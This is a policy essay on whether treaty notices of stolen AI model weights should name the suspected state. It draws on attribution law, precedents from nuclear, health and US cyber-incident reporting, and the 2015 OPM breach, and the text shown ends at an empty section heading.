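# Should a notice of stolen AI model weights name the state suspected of the theft?

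## Weight breach notices and what it means to name a state

A weight breach notice is a message in which one state tells other states, or an international body, that someone has stolen or leaked the weights of an AI model. The notifying state would usually be the one where the developer is based. States do not yet send such notices. Any agreement that created them would have to settle what a notice contains, and the item likely to cause the most trouble is the identity of the thief when the thief appears to be another government. A treaty could require the notifying state to name the suspected state, meaning the state it believes carried out, ordered or sponsored the theft. It could also let the notifying state decide whether to name the suspect, or it could exclude the name from the notice. Choosing between these rules requires some idea of what it means to name a state in a notice, which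 is partly a technical question and partly a legal one.

### What a thief gets

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without training it. Training is expensive. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy costs far less, because the thief pays only for computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that engineers fix before training, but might be able to work it out from the weights. Both models are old and the sums have changed, but the argument depends only on the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running a copy.

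A developer cannot recall model weights once they have been copied. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, points out that whoever holds stolen weights can also remove the developer's safeguards, while the original model keeps working as before. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Those were leaks onto the public internet, not thefts by a government, so they show only that the loss is permanent. RAND also judged in 2024 that developers could not yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, which include the intelligence services of large states.

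Other countries have a stake in a weight theft because the harm may fall outside the country where the theft took place. A model that helps its user find flaws in software can be used against any country's networks. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) therefore put weight exfiltration (copying the weights out of the developer's systems) on a short list of events that should be reported to other governments at once, before anyone has confirmed harm. They borrow the logic from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a single case of smallpox is notifiable. They argue that an early alarm is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is probable if nobody acts, and no single actor can see both how the danger develops and the damage it causes. A developer may well see the weights leave, but Gomez and Machado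 observe in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that it is unlikely to see what the thief then does with them.

The proposal is supported more by analogy than by testing. Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten incidents, none of which was a theft of weights. Still, none of their eight criteria depends on who was responsible, so a state could owe the notice on the day of the theft without having any idea who the thief was.

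No known treaty in force would make the proposal a duty, though it is hard to prove that none exists. Drafts are circulating. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, for example, would require its parties to prohibit work towards artificial superintelligence, but it binds nobody.

### A report, a notice and an accusation

One theft can give rise to several documents, which differ in author, reader and purpose.

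The developer may have to report the theft to its own authorities. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, and the EU's AI Act both contain reporting duties, but Gomez and colleagues find that these mostly apply only after harm has occurred. On their reading of SB 53, stolen weights count as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage. A government that relied on company reports alone might therefore have nothing to pass on in the weeks when a notice would be most useful.

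A weight breach notice is a warning from one government to another. It can stay confidential, perhaps sent over a dedicated line such as the planned US–China channel for AI incidents. Governments already discuss culprits privately. *Attribution*, a legal reference page from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, includes a 2018 statement by the UK's attorney general that Britain sometimes attributes a cyber operation publicly and sometimes tells only the country concerned. A notice under a treaty would be more awkward because it would go to every party, and the suspected state may be one of them.

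Attribution is any judgment about who is responsible for an operation, whether or not it is published. Public attribution is an official public statement that a named state or group carried it out. In *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?*, Egloff separates the two by purpose. Investigators first try to establish what happened, which he calls sense-making. Governments may then release the result to influence how others interpret the event, which he calls meaning-making. This can serve to disrupt the attacker, set rules of behaviour or shape international law over time. When several governments accuse together (joint attribution), they lend one another credibility that a single accuser with secret evidence may lack. In December 2017, for example, Britain and six partners blamed North Korean actors for the WannaCry ransomware attack. Public attribution can also have adverse effects,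 and *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2023) concludes that governments should weigh the possible ones case by case.

A confidential notice that names a state falls somewhere between these activities, because it shares the investigators' judgment with others but not with the public. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, so a government that names a state in a notice to fifty others would be wise to write it as though it might be published.

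### From a server to a government

Attribution has several levels, each relying on different evidence. Investigators usually start with the servers the attacker came through, the servers' addresses and the malicious code left behind. They then try to identify the people who carried out the attack from their habits, methods and the timing of their work. Finally, they try to determine which government, if any, those people serve, and forensic traces are rarely enough to establish this. France says it considers the attacker's infrastructure and its location, methods of operation, the timeline of the attacker's activities and the effects sought. Germany also considers human intelligence, the suspect's motive and the plausibility of other explanations. Other explanations matter because attackers can plant evidence that points to somebody else, which is known as a false flag.

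*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint work by Chinese and European legal scholars, distinguishes three kinds of attribution. Technical attribution identifies the origin, methods and infrastructure of an operation. Political attribution is a declaration of who is responsible, often based on intelligence. Legal attribution is a determination of whether the law treats the conduct as the state's own. The Dutch government uses the same three terms.

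The levels matter for treaty drafting because "naming a state" is vague. A notice might report that the weights went to servers in a certain country, or it might name a hacking group that private security firms have long associated with a certain ministry. Neither statement accuses a government, but most readers would conclude that the government was responsible. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) cautions that the fact that an operation came from a state's territory or infrastructure "may be insufficient in itself" to attribute it to that state. Attackers routinely rent and hijack machines abroad. If a treaty barred notices from naming the suspected state but allowed them to give the location of the servers, they would still convey much of the accusation. But defenders in other countries need the addresses of those servers to look for the same intruder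 in their own networks.

The standard text on legal attribution is a set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but Chen and colleagues, like most governments that have commented, treat the rules on attribution as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

Article 4 attributes the conduct of state organs to the state, so a theft of weights by a military cyber command or an intelligence agency is a theft by the state. Under Article 7, this holds even if the officers exceeded their orders, but not if an officer steals purely for private gain. A body that domestic law does not recognise as an organ can still count as one if it acts in "complete dependence" on the state, as a mere instrument.

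Many hackers do not fit that description. They may be contractors, criminals or patriots whom a government tolerates and occasionally pays. Article 8 covers them only if they acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and courts have disagreed about how much control is enough. The International Court of Justice requires "effective control", meaning control over how the particular operation begins, proceeds and ends. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted "overall control" of an organised group, where the state equips, trains or finances the group and helps plan its operations. Brazil, the Netherlands and Norway have adopted the stricter test for cyber operations, and the Dutch government adds that funding alone does not meet it.

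If a criminal group steals weights on its own initiative and a ministry buys them the following week, the theft is probably not the state's act under Article 8, because nobody in government instructed or controlled the thieves when they broke in. It would become the state's act under Article 11 if the state acknowledged the theft and adopted it as its own, but a buyer of stolen weights has good reason to keep the purchase secret. The common-sense notion of a state "behind" a theft is wider than the legal one, and a treaty that referred to states that "sponsored" a theft would cover some that are not legally responsible for it.

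### Naming a thief without alleging a breach

A theft that is plainly the state's own act does not necessarily break the law. Responsibility under the articles requires both conduct attributable to the state and a breach of an international obligation, and it is hard to identify an obligation that copying a file breaches. The traditional view is that peacetime espionage does not as such violate international law.

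Kurosaki groups governments by what they think sovereignty forbids in computer networks. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access by a state to infrastructure on another's territory is a violation, whatever its effects. Austria took a similar position in 2024 and extended it to industrial espionage. On that view, a state that steals weights violates sovereignty as soon as it gains access. Most Western governments also require physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions. A theft of weights can involve none of these, as the developer's system keeps running. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a free-standing rule in cyberspace and relies instead on the ban on intervention, which requires coercion. The United States has avoided committing itself. Kurosaki's explanation is that both countries conduct intrusions of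 their own and do not want to outlaw them.

Kurosaki expects the stricter view to prevail, partly because governments have begun to treat weights as national security assets. The United States briefly imposed export controls on advanced weights, but rescinded the rule in May 2025. His forecast is reasonable but uncertain. Customary law depends on what states, especially those most affected, do and believe the law requires. Kurosaki grants that domestic legislation is not evidence of such a belief, and the two governments he discusses at greatest length have not changed their positions.

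A notifying state can therefore write, as a statement of fact, that another state took the weights, without claiming that anyone breached an obligation. An American or British notice would probably have to take that form, since neither government has a clear legal basis for saying more. But a government that shares the African Union's position, under which unauthorised access is unlawful by definition, would read the same statement as an accusation of wrongdoing. A treaty could address this with a clause providing that naming a state in a notice implies no legal claim, though it is doubtful how far the clause would reassure the named state.

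Merely naming a state has modest legal consequences. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful steps that an injured state may take in response to a wrong. They require a prior breach that is legally attributable to the target, and Chen and colleagues stress that a political attribution cannot establish one. According to CCDCOE, a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country commits a wrongful act itself, even if its mistake was reasonable. Sanctions, expulsions and indictments require no finding of illegality, and they are the responses a named state would mainly have to fear.

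### Evidence and confidence

Governments agree that accusations against states should be backed up, but they disagree about nearly everything that follows from that principle. The 2015 group of experts, drawn from twenty states including China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, noted by consensus that accusations of organising and implementing wrongful acts "should be substantiated". A later group, set up by the General Assembly in 2018, aimed in its consensus report (United Nations, 2021) to add a "layer of understanding" to the earlier reports, not to replace them. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, recounts that both this group and a parallel working group open to all UN members acknowledged the international community's commitment to the 2015 norms.

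The wording leaves room for argument. It uses "should" rather than the mandatory "shall", and it does not specify to whom the accuser owes the substantiation, or how much. It also refers to *wrongful* acts, so a notice that reports who took the weights without calling the taking wrongful arguably falls outside it, though the named state is unlikely to be persuaded.

Eleven governments on CCDCOE's list, including those of Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States, maintain that international law does not oblige them to publish the evidence for an attribution. The UK government applies this to any information underlying the decision, "whatever the nature of the attribution". Several of the eleven add that attribution is a national prerogative, so no state has to announce its conclusion either. A treaty that required names would limit that freedom. Russia,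 by contrast, has asked for the 2015 sentence to become legally binding, and says that states should refrain from public blame unless they supply the necessary technical proof. Russia has an obvious interest in a high bar because it is a frequent target of such accusations, but Eichensehr (2020), an American law professor, independently proposes a rule of international law under which every public attribution must include enough evidence for others to cross-check it.

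Her proposal concerns public attributions, and a confidential notice eases the conflict somewhat. Agencies withhold evidence mainly because showing how they identified the thief may also reveal where they were listening. A notifying state could give selected recipients more evidence than it would publish. But it is unlikely to give the suspected state everything it has, so if that state receives the same notice as everyone else, the notice will contain little evidence.

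When the evidence is secret, readers have to rely on the accuser's stated confidence. Intelligence agencies commonly grade a judgment as low, moderate or high confidence. In American usage, the grade reflects the number of sources, their reliability and how much analysts had to infer, not how likely the judgment is to be true. An agency may think a particular state very probably took the weights but hold that view with low confidence because it rests on one informant.

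Public accusations do not always make such distinctions. When two US agencies blamed the Russian government in October 2016 for hacking the Democratic National Committee, they said that the intelligence community was "confident" but, according to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, offered no evidence. *Official public political attribution of cyber operations*, a study from the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, treats an estimate of probability and the provision of evidence as separate elements of an official attribution, and a government can include one without the other. The law sets no common scale of confidence. Germany asks for a "sufficient level of confidence", the Netherlands for "sufficient certainty", and the United States for reasonable conduct in the circumstances, and each state judges the facts for itself. The treaty will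 have to define the confidence levels used in notices if they are to mean the same thing in every country.

### The three rules

The choice between requiring, permitting and excluding the name comes down to a verb in the treaty text. Under the rule that requires it, the sentence might run:

> "The notice shall identify any State that the notifying State believes to have carried out, ordered or sponsored the theft, and shall state the level of confidence in that belief."

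The duty to name a suspect depends on what the notifying state believes, so a government that has no suspect yet can still send its notice on time. But a government that doesn't want to name its suspect can claim to have none, and other parties would find that hard to disprove.

The permissive rule keeps the confidence level but makes the name optional:

> "The notice may identify any State that the notifying State believes to have carried out, ordered or sponsored the theft, and where it does so shall state the level of confidence in that belief."

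The rule that excludes the name needs no confidence level:

> "The notice shall not identify any State that the notifying State believes to have carried out, ordered or sponsored the theft."

As written, this last sentence applies only to the notice. The notifying state could leave the name out and announce it at a press conference the same day, unless the treaty also restricted what governments may say in public.

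## What existing notification laws ask about the culprit

States have had to warn each other about certain dangers since the sanitary conventions of the 1890s, and anyone drafting a duty to give notice of weight breaches will probably borrow from that tradition. Its rules mostly concern accidents and epidemics. The international texts discussed below require a state to report what happened and sometimes what caused it, but not who was responsible. A US statute does cover responsibility, but only in reports that companies make to their own government.

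### Nuclear accidents

In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl reactor disaster, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a treaty that requires states to warn one another of nuclear accidents. According to its preamble, states need such information "as early as possible" to limit radiological consequences across borders.

The IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) requires two messages. The first must go "forthwith" to the agency and to the states that the release has reached or may reach. It reports the accident, its nature, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The second must follow "promptly" with information that would help the recipients limit the harm. Article 5 lists eight items for this second message, including weather conditions and the protective measures taken. The third item is the "assumed or established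 cause" of the accident and its foreseeable development.

The first message therefore need not mention a cause. In the second, the word "assumed" lets a government report its best guess. It has to send only the data it has at the time and update them at appropriate intervals, so it can warn others before finishing an investigation and correct a wrong guess later. A notice of stolen weights would need the same flexibility, because investigators are likely to know that a file has been taken well before they know how.

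Article 5 does not require a government to identify who caused the accident. If saboteurs wrecked a reactor, the government would seem to meet its duty by giving "sabotage" as the assumed cause. The convention does not prohibit it from also naming a suspect. This is closest to the permissive rule, but only because the convention does not address the matter, so it sets no conditions for naming a suspect, such as stating a confidence level.

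After a nuclear accident, a state must report the cause and development "relevant to the transboundary release" of radioactive material, which suggests that the cause matters insofar as it helps other countries predict what is coming. Knowing a saboteur's nationality doesn't help them predict where a radioactive plume will go, but knowing who stole model weights may help a good deal in predicting what will happen to them. A criminal gang might sell copies or post them online, whereas an intelligence service would more likely keep the model to itself and use it quietly. If drafters copied the nuclear wording and asked for the cause "relevant to the spread of the weights", some governments could reasonably read it as a request for the culprit's identity. It would be better to state expressly whether the notice must name the culprit.

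The convention also lets recipients use the second message without restriction unless the notifying state provides it in confidence. But the agency must pass the contents to any party that requests them, and the text contains no exception for confidential material. Confidentiality therefore seems to limit how recipients may use the information more than who may have it. That hardly matters for radiation readings, but under a treaty on model weights with the same rule, the suspected state could be the one requesting the information.

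A named state might also have a legal remedy. Under the IAEA convention, a party can take a dispute over how to interpret or apply it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice if a year of consultation fails to settle it, although states may opt out of this. If a treaty on stolen weights had the same clause and required notices to name suspects, a named state could ask a tribunal to examine the grounds for naming it. The notifying state might then have to reveal its intelligence or risk losing the case. A government that foresaw this would have another reason to claim that it had no suspect.

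### Disease outbreaks and the word "intentional"

The nuclear convention is about accidents and does not deal separately with attacks. Health negotiators did confront the problem of attacks when they drafted the World Health Organization (WHO)'s *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), its rules on the international spread of disease. The Regulations bind every WHO member state that does not opt out, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Updated* (2026), a guide to states' duties under the Regulations as amended in 2014, 2022 and 2024.

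In *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security*, Fidler (2005) describes how the 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations widened the duty to notify. He is an American law professor who wrote a legal analysis of the draft for WHO, and he plainly admires the result, but he documents the negotiations from the official papers. The previous version covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Under the revision, a state must notify WHO of any event that may constitute an international public health emergency. A single case of smallpox or SARS counts automatically. For most other events, officials answer four questions: whether the impact on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If at least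 two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO. A government can answer all four questions without knowing whether anybody caused the outbreak.

Three successive drafts, from January 2004 to January 2005, also included an article on deliberate attacks. In the last draft, WHO put the article in square brackets, which mark unsettled text. If a state had evidence that someone had intentionally released a biological, chemical or radiological agent on its territory, it would have had to provide "all relevant public health information, materials and samples", consistent with its security and law enforcement requirements. It would not have had to say who had released the agent.

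Even so, governments could not agree on it. The United States wanted such a requirement, but Brazil proposed deleting the article, as did Iran on behalf of WHO's Eastern Mediterranean members. Ten South American governments, including Brazil's, argued that it was unnecessary because the Regulations would already cover a release that endangered other countries. Fidler also describes fears that the politics of weapons of mass destruction would entangle WHO, whose medical work depends on its neutrality.

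Negotiators settled the matter only at their last session, in May 2005, by removing every mention of intentional release. The remaining text, Article 7, requires a state with evidence of an unexpected or unusual public health event on its territory, "irrespective of origin or source", to give WHO all relevant public health information if the event may constitute an international emergency. Fidler finds it unclear what this adds to the general duty in Article 6, but concludes that the Regulations still apply to suspected attacks.

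The US government took the same view when it accepted the Regulations. Its January 2007 note, listed in the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *International Health Regulations (2005)*), records its understanding that states must notify potential emergencies whether the release is natural, accidental or deliberate. Iran objected to the American reservation and understandings in June 2007, partly because it said the reservation about federalism allowed the United States to evade its obligations.

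The dispute concerned a smaller step than the one a treaty on weights might take. The contested article would have required a victim state to share health information about an event openly treated as an attack, but not to name the attacker, and some governments found even that unacceptable. A notice that reports a theft of weights already treats the event as deliberate, because theft is deliberate by definition. Drafters could instead follow Article 7 and have states report that weights have left the developer's control, irrespective of origin or source. This wording would cover an employee's leak or a badly configured server as well as espionage, and a government could send the notice before it knew which had occurred.

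However, the 2005 compromise is weaker evidence against naming than it may appear. The rejected article also required samples for verification, which is itself intrusive, and the South American complaint was about duplication. WHO needs every government's cooperation to contain epidemics, whereas an office that only forwarded notices about stolen weights would have less to lose by offending one.

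Article 9 comes closer to requiring one state to report on another. According to the American note, a state must tell WHO, "as far as practicable", about evidence it receives of a public health risk outside its own territory that may lead to the international spread of disease. The United States added that it would not consider a notification practicable if it undermined the ability of American forces to operate effectively. It wanted this exception even though Article 9 concerns risk, not guilt. If states had a duty to name the state suspected of stealing model weights, governments would probably claim a similar exception to protect intelligence sources. Since governments often rely on intelligence to link hackers to a state, that exception could cover many of the cases in which other countries would most want the name.

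### A separate route for suspected sabotage

Under Annex 13, the International Civil Aviation Organization's rules for investigating air accidents, investigators look for causes to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame. If they suspect sabotage, they report it separately to the security authorities.

International health law has a similar division. Fidler points out that the Regulations never require WHO to determine whether a state has violated an arms control treaty, while the UN Security Council remains free to take up a suspected attack. In March 2005, while the Regulations were still being negotiated, the UN Secretary-General said he was ready to bring to the Council's attention any overwhelming outbreak of infectious disease that threatened international peace and security.

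The equivalent for model weights would be a technical notice to all parties and a second channel for the accusation. Governments could even create a separate body to make the accusation, as they did for chemical attacks in Syria. Parties could then receive the warning without taking a position on who was to blame. The technical notice could also go out at once and the accusation months later, or not at all.

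The arrangement suits aviation better than the theft of model weights. Sabotage rarely causes crashes, so a safety investigator can usually finish the work without addressing anyone's guilt. A theft always has a culprit, and the technical details that defenders abroad need are also clues to the culprit's identity. The second channel needs a recipient that can act on the accusation. The Security Council is unpromising if the suspected state is a permanent member, because that state can veto any action.

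### What governments ask their own companies

Domestic reporting rules require more information. Article 23 of NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity directive, requires organisations to tell their national authorities whether they suspect that a malicious act caused a significant incident, but not to identify the culprit. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) goes further and calls for identifying information on any actor that the company reasonably believes to be responsible.

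American companies do not yet have to comply. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which will receive the reports, proposed a rule to implement the statute in April 2024 and sent the final version for White House review on 1 October 2026. It was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. Companies would then have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. They would also have to supplement their reports as they learned more, so a company without a suspect on the third day might have one to add later.

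The final rule will determine how far the duty extends to AI developers. CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, and Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) lists information technology among the affected industries. According to National Law Review's summary, a substantial loss of confidentiality can make an incident reportable. A theft of weights fits that description well, since the developer loses only exclusive possession of the file. California's SB 53 applies directly to AI developers but would be less useful here, because Gomez and colleagues read it as covering stolen weights only after physical harm has occurred.

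CISA already collects reports through an online form, which is voluntary for most organisations outside the federal government. In November 2026 it added more detailed questions about malware, hacking techniques and insider threats, and adopted MITRE ATT&CK, a standard vocabulary for describing attackers' methods. MeriTalk reports that these changes should help the agency compare incidents and find connections. Governments could use the same vocabulary in a weight breach notice. Countries that had seen the same intruder might then recognise a common pattern, even if none of them had named a suspect. However, a distinctive pattern may also reveal the culprit.

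The table compares the nuclear, health and American texts.

| Text | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Cause | Culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA convention, Articles 2 and 5 (1986) | State to the agency and affected states | First message "forthwith", details "promptly" | "Assumed or established cause", in the second message | Not requested, but not barred |
| Health Regulations, draft Article 45 (January 2005, not adopted) | State to WHO | None stated | Applied only to suspected intentional releases | Not requested |
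| Health Regulations, Article 7 (2005) | State to WHO | No separate one; Article 6 applies | All relevant public health information, "irrespective of origin or source" | Not requested |
| CIRCIA (2022, final rule pending) | Company to CISA | 72 hours after reasonable belief that an incident occurred | Reporting details await the final rule | Identifying information on actors reasonably believed responsible |

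### Why a government may ask for a name and not pass it on

CISA can treat a company's suspicion as a lead and compare it with other companies' reports and with intelligence the company never sees. If the company has blamed the wrong group, nobody outside the agency needs to hear the mistaken claim. The company also has no foreign policy to protect, and it will have to report once the rule is in force.

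A government that names the suspected state in a notice of stolen weights is giving its own judgment. A mistaken judgment may do harm that a later correction cannot undo, and even a correct one may put intelligence sources at risk. One government also cannot compel another to be candid as Congress can compel a company, least of all about who was responsible, which several governments regard as a matter for each state to decide.

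If the US government wants suspects' names so that it can connect incidents and warn likely targets, other governments have the same reason to want them, and one of them may be the thief's next target. That is a good reason to share names among governments that trust each other, but a weaker reason for a duty to share them with every party. An ally can ask what the suspicion is based on and keep the answer confidential. The suspected state already knows whether it took the weights, so it would mainly learn from the notice that someone suspects it.

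### The limits of an accident rule

The nuclear convention puts the duty to notify on the state with jurisdiction or control over the facility or activity that released the material. That state may be embarrassed, but it can inspect the reactor and predict how the release will develop. After a theft of model weights, the notifying state does not control the stolen copy, and the thief knows most about what will happen next. If drafters applied the nuclear rule literally to weight theft, a state that stole weights might itself have to notify, because it would now control the dangerous activity. A government that had stolen weights in secret would be unlikely to do so.

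A request for the cause is also more ambiguous after a theft than after a reactor accident. If a reactor fails because of a faulty valve, the notifying state can report the cause without accusing a foreign government, and other operators can check their own valves. After a theft, "cause" can mean either the way in, such as a stolen password or a software flaw, or the people who used it. Other developers urgently need to know the way in, because the same method may work against them. Drafters could ask for the method of entry in one clause and deal with the suspected state in another, under whichever of the three rules they chose. A notifying state could then answer the technical question fully without appearing to dodge the political one.

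Another difference from radiation is that a thief can react to being reported. If the suspected state receives the notice, it can abandon the servers listed there or move the stolen copy. Omitting its name does little to prevent this, because the technical details are enough to alert it. The omission mainly protects the notifying government's relationship with the suspected state, and perhaps the sources behind the accusation.

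Rules that leave blame out of accident reports are easiest to accept when every state might have the next accident. A state with reactors has reason to want prompt, frank warnings from others, and it may one day have to give one itself. With theft, states' interests differ more. A government that expects to steal weights, and has none worth stealing, would gain from a rule that keeps the suspect's name out of notices. A government that expects only to be robbed would want at least the freedom to name the suspect. Unlike most other parties, the United States and China could each expect to be the victim in some notices and the suspect in others, because both build advanced models and have large intelligence services.

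## The theft of US personnel records, 2015

In 2015 US investigators had little doubt that China was responsible for copying the personnel files of millions of federal employees, but the government did not formally accuse it. The case is a close precedent for a theft of model weights because the suspect was a rival state and the hackers copied valuable files without destroying anything.

### What the hackers took

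The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps personnel records for the US government, and in 2015 it also held the background checks used for security clearances. Krebs on Security (2015), a security news site, reported that in July 2014 the agency investigated an intrusion that had begun in March, and that the authorities traced it to China. In 2015 OPM found that hackers had also breached two of its record systems. A staff report for the House Oversight Committee, *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), concluded that the 2014 and 2015 intrusions were probably connected.

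The hackers took personnel data on 4.2 million people and background-check records on 21.5 million, according to *OPM Data Breach FAQs* (2015) from the Office of Rep. Wittman. About 3.6 million people were in both groups, and SecurityWeek reported a total of 22.1 million people affected. The background-check records were more sensitive because they covered applicants' health, finances, families and any criminal history. The 21.5 million included 1.8 million people who had never applied for a clearance, mostly applicants' spouses or partners.

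HSDL's *OPM Data Breach* quotes OPM's July 2015 announcement that it had concluded "with high confidence" that hackers had stolen the background-check data. OPM was confident about what they had taken but was not ready to identify them. In September, OPM (2015) raised its count of fingerprint theft victims from 1.1 million to 5.6 million after finding archived records that nobody had analysed. A developer could similarly discover, months after its first notice of stolen weights, that the intruder had also copied a second model.

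OPM wrote to the people affected and offered them protection against identity theft, without naming a culprit. That protection was useful against criminals, but if a foreign intelligence service had the files, employees also needed to know that it might try to recruit them. The government was taking measures against that risk from China while declining to name China publicly.

### A leading suspect but no accusation

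James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, came closest to an official accusation when he called China the "leading suspect" on 25 June 2015 (Garamone, 2015, *OPM computer attack highlights bigger issue*). Federal News Network's *U.S. intelligence chief calls China 'leading suspect' in OPM breach* describes the remark as somewhat offhand, made while he was answering questions after a speech. Clapper also said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did", and that his own agencies would have done the same given the chance. VOA reported that his office confirmed the comments but stressed that the investigation was continuing.

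The administration let China's name circulate without endorsing the accusation. Officials told reporters anonymously that China was responsible. The security firm CrowdStrike used forensic information from the government to trace the breach to hackers it called "affiliated with the Chinese government", according to The Daily Beast's *Team Obama Knows China Is Behind the OPM Hack* (2015). Yet when The Daily Beast asked the National Security Council, the FBI and OPM whether China had done it, all three said they were not ready to identify a culprit.

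By late July the administration had decided against a public accusation. *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game in espionage*, a Washington Post report republished by SBS, gives the fullest account of why. Officials feared that a public case would expose how the United States had identified the hackers, probably by intercepting foreign officials' communications as well as tracing the intrusion. One official said that officials saw too little benefit in attribution to risk losing intelligence.

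US officials were also reluctant to condemn spying that the United States does itself. Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), said he would have stolen equivalent Chinese files "in a heartbeat". A security official worried that if Washington indicted Chinese intelligence officers for this kind of espionage, Beijing might indict NSA staff in return.

Timing was another reason not to accuse China publicly. The Daily Beast's sources said that an accusation in early July would have disrupted the last stage of the Iran nuclear talks, in which China took part, and that a later one could have overshadowed President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. NPR's *In Data Breach, Reluctance to Point the Finger at China* (2015) reports that some China experts saw a further reason for caution, since Beijing often outsourced its hacking to contractors.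 If contractors carried out the theft, whether it was legally China's act would depend on whether China had instructed or controlled them.

Most of these explanations come from anonymous officials, who had an interest in making inaction look prudent. Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, argued that the lack of a response would encourage more spying, since the hackers ran no personal risk. The administration kept other options open. One official suggested imposing sanctions on China without publicly linking them to the breach, then telling Beijing privately that it was part of the reason.

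China denied responsibility even though Washington had not officially blamed it. Segal, in *Stabilizing Cybersecurity in the U.S.-China Relationship*, records that Beijing called the claim that it was behind the theft "irresponsible and unscientific".

Attorney General Barr eventually accused China of the OPM theft in a prepared speech in February 2020, *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*. He was announcing charges against four Chinese officers over the theft of data from the credit agency Equifax, and he listed the OPM theft among China's acts. By then, more than four years had passed since Clapper's remark, and the Iran talks and Xi's visit were long over. If a notice must name the suspected state soon after a theft, the notifying state can't wait for such diplomatic concerns to pass.

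### The 2014 indictment and the 2015 understanding

The United States had been much more open about commercial theft. In May 2014 it indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking six American victims in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* calls these the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking. American officials distinguished such cases from the OPM theft because the officers had allegedly stolen secrets to help Chinese companies, and the United States says its own spies do not steal secrets to help companies.

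Beijing responded barely an hour after the United States announced the indictment, The Hindu reported. It lodged a protest and said the charges were based on "deliberately fabricated facts", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014). DW's *China summons US ambassador* reports that Beijing also summoned the ambassador and suspended the bilateral cyber working group, citing American "lack of sincerity". The two governments had used that group to discuss the problem the indictment was about.

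A notice of stolen weights that named China might likewise endanger the channel used to send it. But an indictment is harsher than a notice, because it names individual officers, threatens them with prison and is public from the start. A confidential notice would therefore probably provoke a milder reaction than China's in 2014.

Sixteen months later the two presidents reached an understanding on commercial theft, as Segal (2022) describes in *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge*. In the summer of 2015 news reports suggested that Washington was about to sanction Chinese state companies and senior officials for cyber theft. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's visit, so Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, a high-ranking Communist Party official, to negotiate. In September Xi and Obama announced that neither country would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property"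 to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. The understanding did not cover the OPM theft, because it excluded espionage for national security.

The security firm FireEye found that network compromises by the China-based groups it tracked fell from sixty in February 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016. But Segal notes that the decline appeared to have started before the understanding, and that the hackers may have become harder to detect. China was also reorganising its military cyber units at the time. By 2018 Chinese groups were again targeting foreign companies in industries such as aerospace and semiconductors.

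Segal offers two explanations for the lull. Beijing may have already planned to move commercial espionage from the army to more skilled hackers in the Ministry of State Security, and won diplomatic credit for a pause it needed anyway. Or it may have meant to comply for a while and lost interest once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted technology sales. Under either explanation, the indictment played little part in the lull. It may have made the later threat of sanctions more believable, but the threat immediately preceded the negotiations.

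The American distinction between commercial theft and ordinary espionage is hard to apply to model weights. A spy agency that steals a model to help its own hackers is doing what Washington regards as legitimate espionage. If the agency gives the same file to an AI company in its own country, the theft becomes the kind that the 2015 understanding prohibits. The victim sees only that the weights were copied and may not learn why for months, if ever.

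Still, a frontier model is among a company's most valuable trade secrets, whereas the OPM files belonged to a government. The 2014 indictment therefore suggests that the US government would be more willing to name a suspect after a theft of model weights than it was after the OPM theft, though it would still be reluctant to expose intelligence sources.

### Australia's secret finding

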